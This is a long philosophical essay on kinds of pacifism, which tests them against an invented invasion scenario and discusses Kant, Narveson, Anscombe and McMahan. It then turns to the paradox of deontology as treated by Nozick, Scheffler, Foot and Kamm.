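A householder who refuses to lie to a murderer endangers one friend, while a pacifist who refuses to fight an invading army may endanger thousands of strangers. Critics say that both put their principles ahead of other people's safety. But pacifists have very different reasons for refusing to fight, and some refuse because of the consequences of war.

### Kinds of pacifism

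Absolute pacifists reject war, or all killing, in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* describes the view of one of them, the philosopher Michael Allen Fox. Fox holds that people should not do something immoral to stop others from doing something that may be much worse. He accepts that this rules out military action even to protect people whose rights a government is systematically violating.

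Contingent pacifists reject war under conditions that might not always hold. They may say, for example, that modern weapons kill too many civilians, which leaves open whether a war with other weapons could be right. Tadros (2026), in *On Pacifism*, classes Martin Luther King as a contingent pacifist. King wrote that he was "no doctrinaire pacifist" and saw pacifism as "the lesser evil in the circumstances".

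Pacifists also differ in their reasons. Some think that killing violates a duty to the person killed, and others that war does more harm than good. Duty-based pacifists are usually absolute and outcome-based pacifists usually contingent, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* describes both kinds of reason behind both kinds of pacifism. A duty-based pacifist might think that killing is a grave wrong that only a catastrophe could justify, while an outcome-based pacifist might think that a rule against all war would save the most lives. The charge of indifference does not apply to someone who opposes war because it kills so many people.

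### One invasion and four answers

Suppose an army invades a small country to attack a minority it hates. If nobody fights, it will kill 1,000 civilians. If volunteers defend the border, they will stop the army, but 200 people will die, including 30 villagers killed by the defenders' shells.

| Who dies | If nobody fights | If the volunteers fight |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians the invaders attack | 1,000 | 0 |
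| Villagers near the border | 0 | 30 |
| Defending volunteers | 0 | 50 |
| Invading soldiers | 0 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

An absolute pacifist will not fight. She may care a great deal about the 1,000 civilians, and she may hide them in her house or lie down in front of the tanks. But if she joined the volunteers, she would help kill 150 people, and she thinks no outcome could justify that. She would still refuse if the army were going to kill 100,000.

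A Kantian who accepts defensive force begins by asking what the defenders would be doing to each group of people, not by subtracting 200 from 1,000. The invaders are trying to kill people who have done them no wrong, so the defenders may stop them, by killing them if nothing less will work. The volunteers have chosen to run the risk. The villagers are the difficult case because they have not threatened anyone or agreed to anything. Many Kantians would say that the defenders may fire if they do not aim at the villagers, do what they can to spare them, and do not kill too many of them for what the defence achieves. The last condition requires a judgement about outcomes. Thirty deaths to prevent 1,000 would probably meet it, and 900 would not. But if the volunteers could stop the invasion only by shelling the invaders' families to break the army's morale, this Kantian would refuse, even if the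 shells killed only 30 people and no soldier on either side had to die.

If the defence is certain to work, an act-consequentialist will fight, because fighting saves 800 lives. If it might fail, and the invaders would then kill the 1,000 civilians anyway, the expected number of deaths from fighting is 200 + 1,000 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is less than 1,000 only if *p* is greater than 0.2, so she should not fight if the volunteers have one chance in ten. She also has to consider other options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of pacifism often compare war with doing nothing, when they should compare it with organised nonviolent resistance.

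A rule-consequentialist pacifist may accept this arithmetic and still refuse to fight. Suppose ten governments in similar crises follow the rule "fight when fighting will save lives". Two of them judge correctly and save 800 lives each, for a total of 1,600. The other eight exaggerate the danger and start unnecessary wars that kill 500 people each, for a total of 4,000. A rule against all war would have left 2,400 more people alive. The pacifist refuses even though fighting would save lives this time, because she thinks people do better by keeping such a rule than by trusting their judgement.

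Her argument works only if there is no better rule. A critic can propose "fight only when an army has already crossed the border and begun killing", which would prevent most unnecessary wars and permit this defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that her evidence comes from past wars, and that new weapons or strategies could make future wars less harmful. The results of a rule against war also depend on who follows it. If nearly everyone accepted the rule, there would be hardly any invaders and the results would be excellent, but that does not settle what people should do about a neighbour who has rejected it.

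### Kant on force and war

Kant was not a pacifist. In the Doctrine of Right, the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he argues that people may use force to protect freedom (6:230–231):

1. An act is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law.
2. Someone who hinders another person's rightful freedom does wrong.
3. Force that prevents this hinders a hindrance to freedom.
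4. So such force is consistent with freedom under a universal law, and is right.

If a man locks a traveller in his cellar, a rescuer who breaks down the door and pushes the captor aside does not take away any freedom the captor was entitled to. Kant thinks this follows from what a right is. In his view, to say that a lender has a right to repayment just means that someone may make the borrower pay (6:232).

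Inside a state, courts and police use this force on everyone's behalf. States have no court above them, so Kant allows a state wronged by another to defend its rights with its own force (6:346). He thinks states ought to leave this lawless condition and says reason forbids war (6:354), but he does not tell them to disarm while their neighbours are armed.

Kant was much stricter about how states may get people to fight. Some rulers, he says, seem to think that because their country's population has grown under their government, they can use it up as a farmer uses up his potatoes and poultry (6:345). He replies that citizens are ends in themselves and must consent to each war through their representatives. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he says that standing armies should in time disappear altogether (8:345). One of his reasons is about results, since standing armies frighten other states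 into arming themselves, and the cost becomes so great that rulers start wars to be rid of it. His other reason is that hiring people to kill or be killed seems to use them as machines in the hands of the state. He makes an exception for citizens who train voluntarily from time to time to defend their country.

Kant would therefore allow the volunteers to fight. A critic who uses the pacifist to illustrate Kant's own ethics has chosen someone Kant would have disagreed with.

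### Pacifism and the humanity formula

Kant may still have misjudged what follows from his principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that anyone can rule out war with the universal law test, but suggests that pacifists might be able to use the humanity formula. Their usual argument is short:

1. Nobody may treat people merely as means.
2. Those who wage war treat people merely as means.
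3. So nobody may wage war.

Vanda Božičević Metzger defends the second premise in *The Argument for Anti-War Pacifism* (Blog of the APA, 2026). She argues that governments prepare for war with propaganda that keeps citizens from thinking critically, that armies train recruits to see enemies as targets, and that generals treat their own soldiers as numbers in calculations. Metzger thinks that weighing expected deaths against a military goal is "immoral in principle", because the planners claim an authority over other people's lives that they do not have. She does not think voluntary enlistment solves the problem, since people who give up their freedom to decide can hardly be making a free and rational decision.

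If that last point were right, fire chiefs would also wrong their firefighters, who promise to obey orders in danger, and nobody thinks they do. Much of what Metzger says about propaganda and training is true of many armies, but it is a reason to object only to those armies. Kant had similar objections to standing armies and still approved of citizens who trained to defend themselves.

The killing itself is harder to excuse, but someone who shoots an invader is not obviously using him. The volunteers would be better off if the invader had stayed at home, whereas a terror bomber needs his victims to be there. So the second premise seems false of the volunteers, at least in what they do to the invading soldiers.

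Soran Reader's version of the argument avoids this problem because it does not rely on the idea of using people. She holds that respect for persons as ends in themselves requires us not to kill them. An invader is a person, so we may not kill him. The usual objection is that what gives people this status is worth fighting for, a point the philosopher David Luban makes about human rights. The 1,000 civilians are persons too. Reader can reply that respect governs how people act towards others, and does not require them to reduce the number of killings by killing.

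She still has to explain why respect for the invader requires leaving him free to kill. Nagel thought that hostile treatment of a person must be a response to something about that person, which one could in principle point out to them. The volunteers can tell the invader that he is attacking people who have done him no wrong, and that they will stop shooting if he stops advancing. This does not seem disrespectful to him, but they have nothing similar to say to the 30 villagers.

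Robert Holmes argues that morality is about individuals, whereas wars defend collectives such as nations. Metzger agrees, and objects to treating a state as if it were a person defending its own life. This is a good argument against fighting over a disputed island or a nation's honour, but it is weaker when an army is coming to kill people. McMahan (2010), in *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, points out that if enough citizens of one state defend themselves and each other, their acts of defence can together amount to a war. A pacifist who accepts violence in personal self-defence therefore can't reject every war merely because it is a war.

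Metzger also concedes that a looming genocide leaves a group no alternative but to fight for its own preservation. This case is very close to the invented invasion, and the concession makes her a contingent pacifist, though her argument from the humanity formula seemed to condemn all wars.

### Narveson's argument that pacifism is incoherent

The best-known argument against pacifism does not mention the number of deaths at all. Jan Narveson (1965), in *Pacifism*, argued that it is incoherent to say that everyone ought not to resist violence with force. Fabre (2014), in *Jan Narveson, ‘Pacifism’*, a retrospective written for the journal *Ethics*, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

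1. Pacifists think that using violence against people is always wrong, so they think that everyone has a right not to suffer violence.
2. Anyone who has a right also has a right to do whatever is necessary to prevent others from violating it.
3. Sometimes only force will prevent violence.
4. So everyone has a right to use force in those cases.
5. But pacifists say that nobody has a right to use force.

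Fabre explains that Narveson thought people may decline to defend themselves and have no basic duty to defend others, though someone who lives in a community whose members expect each other to defend one another should do so or emigrate. So even if the argument succeeds, a person who stays at home contradicts herself only if she says that the volunteers are wrong to go.

Most of the criticism concerns the second premise. Fabre says it begs the question, because pacifists deny that having a right includes a right to do whatever would protect it. The premise would also give me a right to kill dozens of innocent bystanders if that were the only way to stop somebody from pinching my nose, which is absurd. And people often have rights that they may not enforce themselves. A lender, for example, has a right to her money but may not break into the borrower's house at night to get it.

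A weaker premise is more plausible. Thomson (1990) says that, *other things being equal*, a person may defend herself against someone who tries to break her nose, and few people would disagree. But a pacifist can accept this and still say, without contradicting herself, that other things are not equal when the only defence is to kill, though she may be wrong.

Kant's view that rights carry an authority to coerce is close to Narveson's second premise, but it deals better with the bystanders. Kant allows force against a person who is hindering someone's freedom, and the bystanders aren't hindering anything. His argument gives less guidance on how much force is too much. If I could stop the nose-pincher only by shooting him, that too would hinder a hindrance to my freedom, and Kant would need another principle to explain why I may not shoot him.

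Pacifists can also reject the first premise. Fabre points out that they may object only to killing or gravely injuring people and accept other kinds of force, so they can consistently approve of police who handcuff a burglar. They must still answer what she calls the "what about your mother?" objection, that if any killing is justified, surely killing a brutal murderer to save one's mother is. The objection is powerful, but it relies on a moral judgement that pacifists do not share, and does not show that they are confused.

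Tadros presents Narveson's complaint in a different form, as a question to pacifists: if they care so much about peace, "why are you unwilling to kill for it?" Put that way, the argument has these steps:

1. Pacifists value peace.
2. People who value something should be willing to do whatever will bring about more of it.
3. Sometimes only violence will bring about more peace.
4. So pacifists should sometimes be willing to use violence.

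The second step assumes that valuing peace means promoting it, by whatever conduct brings about the most peace. A pacifist may think that she should honour peace instead, by being peaceful herself. Similarly, someone who values honesty does not seem inconsistent if she refuses to tell a lie that would make three other people more honest. Consequentialists will say that the pacifist is mistaken about value. They may be right, but they would have to argue for it, and the accusation of incoherence obscures that need.

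Narveson's original argument rests on the more modest assumption that a right permits its holder to act to secure it, as well as limiting what others may do. This assumption does not require anyone to minimise violence across the world, and Kant reached a similar conclusion without adding up violence.

In 2013 Narveson admitted that calling pacifism contradictory was "perhaps going too far". He argued instead that it was self-defeating. If only peaceful people give up force, violent people can gain by attacking them, so it is rational to make sure that violence is never one-sided. Unlike the charge of contradiction, this objection depends on what will happen. It is a serious problem for anyone who recommends pacifism as a way to get peace, but less of one for those who think killing is wrong whether or not it works. Narveson also noted that many contemporary pacifists would accept a defensive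 war if it were necessary, but deny that it ever is.

In *War*, Narveson (2023) takes an argument for defence from Thomas Hobbes. Everyone is worse off if people may attack one another, so they have reason to agree to live at peace. But they have no reason to keep the peace with someone who will not keep it with them. He considers the Ukrainians who resisted Russia's invasion an almost perfect example. A pacifist could answer that she never thought morality was a bargain, and that she has moral duties even to people who break their side of a bargain.

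Ryan (1983), in *Self-Defense, Pacifism, and the Possibility of Killing*, interprets pacifism as a sceptical position that puts the burden of proof on its opponents: nobody has produced a compelling argument for why killing another person could be permissible. One of his puzzles is that a victim who kills in self-defence has to act before the attacker has killed anyone, so when the fight is over, only the victim has killed. But it seems wrong to compare the attacker's death with the harm he had done by then, because the victim was preventing her own death and could not wait for it to happen before deciding whether her response was proportionate.

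### Killing innocent people in war

Anscombe, who thought it was always murder to kill innocent people as a means to something else, was a severe critic of pacifism. In "War and Murder" (1961) she objected that pacifists teach people to see no difference between shedding innocent blood and shedding any human blood. She thought that most people who hear that all killing is wicked will still go to war when they think they have to. Having decided that they must do something wicked, they will see no reason to spare civilians.

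It is striking that an absolutist would object to a doctrine because of its results. The complaint may well be true, but it does not show that pacifism is false. Pacifists can say that they are not to blame for people who accept only half of what they teach.

Parkin (2017), in *Conditional and contingent pacifism*, replies that Anscombe "had it backwards". She accused pacifists of forgetting the law against killing the innocent, but she would let an army fire shells that it knows will kill villagers, provided it does not intend their deaths. Pacifists who think intention makes little difference would forbid the shelling, so in Parkin's view they remember the law better than she does. The reply works for pacifists who object to war because it kills the innocent, but not for those Anscombe had in mind, who think shooting an invader is as bad as shooting a villager.

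Parkin defends two views that rely on innocence. Conditional pacifists hold that a war is unjustified if it kills innocent people, and every modern war does. They think the duty not to kill is so much stronger than the duty to save that nobody may kill innocent people to save others. They would therefore not fire the shells that kill the 30 villagers. Contingent pacifists think that people may kill the innocent to prevent a great enough harm to others, but that hardly any actual war meets this condition.

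McMahan thinks contingent pacifism is the most plausible kind, though he rejects it. On this view, a person may knowingly kill someone innocent only if not doing so would have *vastly* worse results. Whether the volunteers may fight depends on how many of the people they kill are innocent. If only the villagers are innocent, the volunteers kill 30 innocent people to save 1,000, or one for every 33 saved. If the invading soldiers are innocent as well, the volunteers kill 150 innocent people, or one for nearly every seven saved.

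Contingent pacifists argue that most soldiers in unjust wars are innocent in the relevant sense. Many are conscripts who face punishment if they refuse to fight. They cannot check what their government tells them, and even experts on the ethics of war disagree about which wars are just. It seems harsh to say that someone who does wrong under duress and through blameless ignorance has lost the right not to be killed.

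McMahan doubts that these excuses cover many soldiers. The Germans who invaded Poland could see that they were killing people who had been living peacefully in their own country. They must also have known that many soldiers fight in unjust wars while believing them just, which should have made them question whether their own war was just. As for duress, many young Americans who thought the Vietnam War was wrong could have gone to Canada or to prison. Fighting threatened greater harm than prison did, and McMahan suspects that many of them fought because they feared seeming cowardly. He accepts that most soldiers in unjust wars are much less to blame than murderers, but he thinks that any blame at all makes them liable to attack by people who are wholly innocent.

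Parkin accepts that duress is a poor excuse but thinks McMahan sets the standard for liability to attack too low. Whether a young man in 1939 lived in Britain or in Germany was largely a matter of luck. Many soldiers also contribute very little to the war. Parkin cites a survey in which only 15 to 25 per cent of Allied soldiers in the Second World War fired at the enemy when they had the chance. Historians have disputed that figure, but his argument does not depend on it, since many soldiers never see combat and some civilians contribute more than those soldiers do. If a small contribution and a little blame were enough to make a soldier liable, many civilians would be liable too, and armies could justifiably bomb cities.

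This is a good objection to the claim that any blame is enough, but it gives less support to pacifism. Even if Parkin is right and all 120 invaders are innocent, the volunteers would still be saving 1,000 people who are not attacking anybody. A contingent pacifist has to say whether 1,000 deaths are vastly worse than 150 and, if they are not, what number would be enough, so she is taking outcomes into account whatever she answers.

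### Clean hands and responsibility

The German sociologist Max Weber made the most famous political version of the charge that duty ignores outcomes in his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation". He contrasted an ethic of conviction with an ethic of responsibility. Someone with an ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God. If the results are bad, he blames the world or other people's stupidity. Someone with an ethic of responsibility thinks that he must answer for the foreseeable results of what he does, and has no right to assume that other people are good. Weber thought that a politician who follows the Sermon on the Mount and does not resist evil by force will be responsible for its spread.

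Pacifists and non-pacifists can each act on either of Weber's two ethics. A contingent pacifist like King, who thinks violence will make things worse, is acting on an ethic of responsibility. An officer who orders a hopeless last stand for the sake of honour is acting on an ethic of conviction. Weber also thought a responsible person could refuse to do something because it is wrong. He admired the politician who has felt the full weight of the consequences and still reaches a point where he says, like Luther, that he can do no other.

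The claim that the pacifist is responsible for the deaths also has a problem. Kant's rule of imputation does not settle the question, because applying it requires first knowing what her duty was, as with the householder's lie. Weber's claim has a similar weakness, since the pacifist can agree that she must take the foreseeable deaths seriously and answer for her choice, but deny that she is responsible for them in the way that the invaders are.

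Many critics say more bluntly that pacifists let others die to keep their own hands clean. In the essay *Quaker Peace Testimony*, a self-described pacifist finds this charge hard to escape in the case of Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge government was killing its own people until Vietnam invaded. The writer cannot bring themselves to say that the Vietnamese should have left the Cambodians to die to keep their own hands pure.

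Nagel replies in *War and Massacre* that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity for a good end makes no sense. If the end justifies the killing, the person who kills has done nothing wrong and has sacrificed no integrity. If it does not, the good end is no excuse. The clean-hands objection therefore assumes that the pacifist ought to fight, which is the point in dispute.

This answers the accusation of self-absorption, but it doesn't help show that the pacifist is right to refuse to fight. She can't give as her reason that killing would dirty her hands, since it would do so only if it were wrong for some other reason. Her reason has to concern the people she would kill. In the Cambodian case, she would have to explain to the Khmer Rouge's victims why respect for their killers, or for the civilians whom the Vietnamese army might hit, was a good enough reason to leave them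 without help. Nagel himself thought that an absolute ban on murder still allowed people to fight soldiers.

Some pacifists say only that their own conscience forbids them to fight, and do not condemn those who do. Tadros finds it hard to see how this could help. If people have a duty to protect others from attack, a person still has that duty even if she is convinced she doesn't.

A separate complaint is that pacifists enjoy a safety that others fight to provide. The Quakers who governed colonial Pennsylvania fought no wars, but *Quaker Peace Testimony* points out that they could rely on the British army. This complaint is about fairness rather than purity. Some pacifists have a good answer to it, because they share the burden by driving ambulances under fire or working without pay in hospitals during a war.

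### Whether fighting saves lives

So far the critic has assumed that fighting would save lives, which is true in the invented invasion because the example is set up that way. In real wars, people have to guess whether fighting will save lives, and they often guess badly.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell opposed the First World War and went to prison for it in 1918. He supported the war against Nazi Germany, and in 1943 he called his position "relative political pacifism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that a war is seldom worth fighting, and that people caught up in the excitement of its outbreak nearly always underestimate the harm it will do. Russell kept the same principles between the wars. He thought a German victory in 1914 would have been less bad than the war, and eventually that a Nazi victory would be worse than another war. As late as 1936,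 in *Which Way to Peace?*, he was still arguing against a war with Germany.

Even the Second World War is harder to assess than people tend to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions pacifists who count nuclear weapons, the division of Europe and the Cold War among its results. Someone who thinks the war was justified has to compare these results with what would have happened if nobody had stopped Hitler. That comparison seems to favour fighting, but it involves a good deal of speculation.

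The evidence about nonviolent resistance is better. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is mainly because far more people will join a strike or a march than will take up arms, and large crowds make soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

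Both methods have since become less successful. In a 2020 article on the future of nonviolent resistance, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Nonviolence still had a large advantage, even though governments had learned how to deal with protest.

These figures are strong evidence against the view that nonviolence never works against ruthless people, but much weaker evidence that a country should not defend its border. Most of the campaigns were against governments, which need their own people to work, pay taxes and obey orders. An invader who wants the land, or wants the inhabitants dead, may not need their cooperation. Some campaigns were against foreign occupiers, but an occupation begins after the invasion has succeeded. The violent campaigns were mostly fought by rebels, not by regular armies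 defending a frontier. People may also choose nonviolence where they already have a good chance of winning. And the figures measure whether a campaign achieved its aims, not how many people died.

A few cases are closer to invasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lithuania in 1990–91, where unarmed civilians turned back Soviet troops. But the Soviet Union was falling apart, and its leaders cared what other countries thought. Pacifists reply that nobody has ever trained and funded a nonviolent defence force the way states do armies, so its prospects are hard to judge.

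In the invented invasion, the choice depends heavily on such judgements. Suppose that nonviolent resistance would lead to 50 deaths and have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the army. The expected number of deaths is then 50 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550. Armed defence would lead to fewer expected deaths only if its chance of success were above 65 per cent, whereas the threshold was 20 per cent when the alternative was to do nothing. An act-consequentialist might well refuse to fight on these figures, and a critic could not accuse her of ignoring results.

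Contingent pacifists need more than this, because they reject war across a very wide range of cases. Tadros doubts that anyone can be so confident about the effects of violence. It is hard to be sure, for example, that force will never be necessary to keep a terrorist organisation from getting a nuclear weapon. He prefers the view of those he calls necessitists, who will use violence, but only when there is no other way to secure the same end. He admires Gandhi and King partly because they looked for peaceful solutions where others saw none, and necessitists also work hard to find such solutions.

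## Whether one may do one wrong to prevent several

An absolute pacifist will not kill one soldier to stop a massacre, so following her principle can lead to more killing. Most people who reject pacifism hold a principle with the same feature, because they think it is wrong to murder one innocent person even to prevent several other murders.

Suppose five people, acting separately, are each about to murder a different stranger. Ann can prevent all five murders, but only by killing a sixth stranger, Carl, who is not threatening anyone. She knows this would work, and nothing else important depends on her choice. Most deontologists say she may not kill him. Consequentialists reply that people who think murder is so terrible ought to want fewer murders.

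In the more familiar example, which Frances Kamm (2024) calls the Transplant Case, a doctor could save five dying patients by killing a healthy person and giving them his organs. Someone may think this wrong because one murder is worse than five deaths from illness. A consequentialist could make that judgement, since it is about the value of results. But deontologists also forbid one murder that would prevent five, as *Illustrating the Paradox of Deontology* (2016) points out. In Ann's case, the special badness of murder seems to be a reason to kill Carl. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology.

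### Side constraints

Robert Nozick described the puzzle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a view on which people should minimize the total amount of rights violations, weighted by their seriousness, and called it a "utilitarianism of rights". On this view, Ann should kill Carl, because one violation is fewer than five.

Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. On this view, Ann should not weigh Carl's right to life against the rights of the other five, because his right already rules out killing him. According to *Consequentializing Constraints*, a teleologist counts not killing as one of the ends that Ann has to weigh against others, whereas a side-constraint theorist holds that she may not kill Carl for the sake of any end.

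Nozick admitted that this could look irrational, because if violating a right is so bad, it seems we should aim for as few violations as possible. He gave the Kantian reply that people are ends and not merely means. Carl would lose his only life and get nothing in return, because the six strangers do not form a larger being for whom the others' survival could outweigh his death.

That is a good reply to anyone who treats six people as if they were one. But the five also have only one life each, and they will get nothing in return if Ann refuses. A consequentialist can agree that all six are separate people and still ask why Ann should let five of them die.

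### Honouring and promoting

Pettit distinguishes honouring a value from promoting it. To honour a value is to exemplify it in one's own conduct, and to promote it is to bring about as much of it as possible, whether in one's own conduct or in other people's. A manager who honours respect for other people treats all her staff with respect, while one who promotes it would humiliate one of them if this shocked five bullies into treating their own staff better. In the same way, Ann honours respect for life if she refuses to kill Carl, and promotes it if she kills him.

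Pettit thinks that honouring a neutral value amounts to promoting a different one. In his view, a manager who honours respect is trying to maximise her own respectful treatment of others. This makes deontologists look preoccupied with themselves, since they seem to want the same good as everyone else, but only when they supply it themselves.

A deontologist does not have to accept this description. Suppose Ann set five deadly traps yesterday, now regrets it, and can disarm them only by killing Carl. If her aim were to do as little killing as possible, she ought to kill him, because otherwise she will have killed five people instead of one. Most deontologists would still forbid it. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, notes that such a constraint would have to refer to the time of action as well as to the agent. We could therefore say that Ann aims not to kill anyone *now*. But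 it seems more natural to say that she refuses because of what she would be doing to Carl.

### Scheffler's argument

Samuel Scheffler gave the paradox its best-known form in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Constraints, which he calls agent-centred restrictions, seem to him to have both real appeal and an air of paradox. Scheffler, in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, sets out the reasoning more fully. Applied to Ann, it runs roughly like this:

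1. Murder is morally objectionable, at least in the sense that it is morally preferable that nobody commit it than that anybody should.
2. It is therefore a desirable goal that there be as few murders as possible.
3. If a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational to choose that option, other things being equal.
4. Killing Carl is certain to achieve this goal better, because there will be one murder instead of five.
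5. Other things are equal.
6. So it is rational for Ann to kill Carl, and a rule against it seems irrational.

The third premise contains the assumption that rational people minimise whatever they have reason to object to. Scheffler calls this "maximizing rationality". Nearly everyone relies on it, not only consequentialists. A householder who dislikes leaks will choose a repair that stops five over a repair that stops one. Egoists reason the same way about their own advantage. Scheffler therefore denies that the argument begs the question. He thinks it troubles deontologists because they reason this way themselves in most of their lives.

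He does not claim to have shown that constraints are indefensible. Someone might show that they are compatible with a maximizing view of rationality, or that maximizing is only one part of being rational. But he thinks a defender must do more than point out how natural constraints seem. Maximizing also seems natural, so an appeal to naturalness alone would leave common sense in conflict with itself.

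Scheffler accepts that people may give their own projects more weight than an impartial calculation would. This permission could explain why Ann does not have to devote her life to preventing murders, and perhaps why she does not have to kill Carl. It does not explain why she would be wrong to kill him if she were willing to.

### Foot on better and worse outcomes

Philippa Foot rejects the second premise. In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1983, revised 1985), she traced the power of consequentialism to the simple idea that nobody could be right to want the worse of two outcomes. She doubted that "better" and "worse" have a clear meaning in a case like Ann's.

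Foot thought that these words get their moral meaning from the virtues, especially benevolence. A benevolent person who can rescue either a large group or a small one will choose the large group, and can sensibly call this the better outcome. But justice is also a virtue, and it forbids Ann to kill Carl. Foot held that comparisons of total outcomes do not extend to acts that justice rules out. If so, Ann is not choosing the worse outcome when she refuses to kill him.

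Scheffler has three objections. He thinks people who are not consequentialists compare overall outcomes all the time. A housing officer might say that her decision is difficult because breaking her promise to one family would do more good overall. He also argues that the paradox does not depend on the idea of a better total outcome. Even if Ann has no such idea, she can see that there will be either one murder or five. Finally, he argues that if the consequentialist's question had no clear meaning, it would be hard to understand why it bothers people, including Foot, who wrote that utilitarianism "tends to haunt" those who don't believe in it.

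The second objection is the most damaging, because counting murders requires no theory of value. Foot could reply that the count gives a benevolent person no reason to want Ann to kill Carl. In the first version of her paper, she says such a person does not wish for "a killing to minimize killings", whoever carries it out. But she needs to explain why not, since benevolent people do wish for fewer deaths.

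Scheffler considers one way to develop her view, on which the virtues are simply the traits a person needs to live well. No impartial standpoint would then be involved, so there would be no shared goal for Ann to frustrate, and injustice would be wrong because it is bad for the unjust. Scheffler objects that this leaves out most of what is wrong with injustice. If Ann kills Carl, the killing is wrong mainly because of what it does to Carl, even if it also makes Ann's life worse.

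### Agent-relative reasons

Another reply is that although one murder is less bad than five, other things are not equal, because Ann has an agent-relative reason not to commit one herself. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes the intuitive view behind this reply, which is that everyone has the same obligation not to violate other people, and that stopping others from breaking it does not justify breaking it oneself.

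Scheffler thinks that the agent-relative reason depends on the agent-neutral one. Suppose Ann could murder a rich uncle and inherit his money without anyone finding out. A deontologist tells her not to, even though she would benefit, because murder is objectionable from a standpoint that considers more than her own interests. If this objection is her reason not to kill, it is puzzling that she may not commit one murder to prevent several. Egoists do not have this problem, because they never claimed that it was objectionable for other people to fail to get what they want.

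McNaughton and Rawling (1998), in *On Defending Deontology*, follow Ross in answering that what is right does not depend entirely on what is good. For example, Lee has a special reason to look after Alex because he is her child. If her reason were only that it is good for parents to look after their children, she would have to desert Alex whenever doing so would somehow lead several other parents to look after theirs. Few people think she should, or find it paradoxical if she refuses.

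McNaughton and Rawling also warn deontologists against replying to consequentialists by proposing a new value. Suppose a deontologist says that killing Carl would fail to respect him. The consequentialist can agree that disrespect is very bad, add it to the list of things to minimise, and point out that five other people are about to suffer it. They call this the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner", because it can absorb any value a deontologist proposes.

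The comparison with parents has an obvious weakness, as its proponents acknowledge. Lee has a special relationship with Alex, but Carl is a stranger to Ann. They suggest that killing Carl would put Ann in a terrible relationship to him, that of killer to victim, which people should avoid almost whatever the consequences. Another suggestion is that all people are already related, perhaps as fellow members of what Kant calls a kingdom of ends. But Ann is related to the other five in that way too, so this does not by itself explain why she owes more to Carl.

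McNaughton and Rawling conclude that the constraint is basic, and that consequentialists can't derive their own principle from anything more basic. This is fair, but it doesn't answer Scheffler's complaint that the constraint conflicts with a kind of reasoning deontologists themselves accept. Lee's case answers him better. If it is rational for her to look after Alex when deserting him would lead to better care for several other children, then rational people do not always maximise what they think desirable. A consequentialist can reply that the world goes better when parents are devoted to their own children, but would then have to explain why this is Lee's reason, when it does not seem to be.

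Henning (2025) looks for the difference in the course of events. The five murders will happen if nobody does anything, whereas Carl will live. Under what Henning calls normative inertia, changing course is harder to justify than staying on track. Henning thinks that earlier defenders of this idea failed to explain why, and offers a moral justification for it. However, the restriction that Henning defends forbids killing one person to save one other. A consequentialist would count that case as a tie, which even a small reason against changing course would break, whereas Ann needs a reason strong enough to forbid the killing even when five lives are at stake.

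### Inviolability

Kamm's best-known defence of constraints appeals to the status of persons. A person is inviolable to the extent that others may not harm them for the sake of another good. If Ann could permissibly kill Carl to prevent five murders, everyone would be less inviolable, because it would be permissible to kill any of them in similar circumstances. Nagel later defended a version of this view, arguing that it is bad for people to suffer certain harms, and "an additional and independent evil" for it to be permissible to harm them in those ways.

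Consequentialists can treat inviolability as a good to be promoted less easily than they can respect. The murderers violate the five people's inviolability but do not take it away, since it remains wrong to kill them. Ann therefore can't give them more of it by killing Carl. If it were permissible for her to kill him, the five would survive, but it would also be permissible for others to kill them when this was necessary to prevent more killings.

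McNaughton and Rawling think the argument fails on every interpretation. It may mean that people benefit from believing they are inviolable. Then Ann should spread the belief as widely as possible, even if she has to kill Carl to do it. Or it may mean that inviolability is so valuable that we should adopt a morality that includes it. But we can't make people inviolable by adopting a morality, any more than we can end suffering by agreeing that its absence would be good. Even if we could, we would have to weigh the value of this status against the extra murders that resulted from respecting it.

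Nagel's actual argument was that everyone would be worse off if there were no rights, and so there are rights. He admitted that it is odd to infer that something is true because it would be better if it were, but thought such an inference might have a place in ethics. McNaughton and Rawling disagree, and they also suspect the argument is circular, because "inviolability" seems to be just another name for having rights.

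These objections are convincing if Kamm and Nagel meant to prove that constraints exist. But Scheffler had also asked for an important fact that only a moral theory with constraints recognises, and inviolability may be one. Shelly Kagan's objection is harder to answer on those terms. He pointed out that a morality that permits Ann to kill Carl gives people a different status, which he called saveability. Others may do more to save them than constraints would allow. The five could say that Ann's refusal shows how little they are worth saving. A defender of Kamm might reply that being available for use in rescuing others is a lower status, however many rescues result. This seems right to many people, but most of them already think that Ann should not kill Carl.

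### Dignity and the drowning swimmers

Kant thinks that people's dignity puts them beyond all price, so that nothing can be given in exchange for them (4:434). Some Kantians conclude that Ann cannot compare Carl with the other five by adding up what they are worth. If they are right, there is no total that she should try to improve, which is another reason to reject Scheffler's second premise.

A Kantian can also reject the third premise. *Intuition, System, and the “paradox” of deontology* says that Kant escapes the paradox by denying that the role of agency is to bring about goodness. Some reasons arise from the past or the present. Ann's reason not to kill Carl might be that he is a person, which is already true and does not require her to produce anything. Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015), in *Non-Consequentialism Demystified*, discuss why such reasons can seem mysterious. People find it obvious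 that the goodness of an outcome is connected to a reason to bring it about, but they may overlook other connections that are just as plausible.

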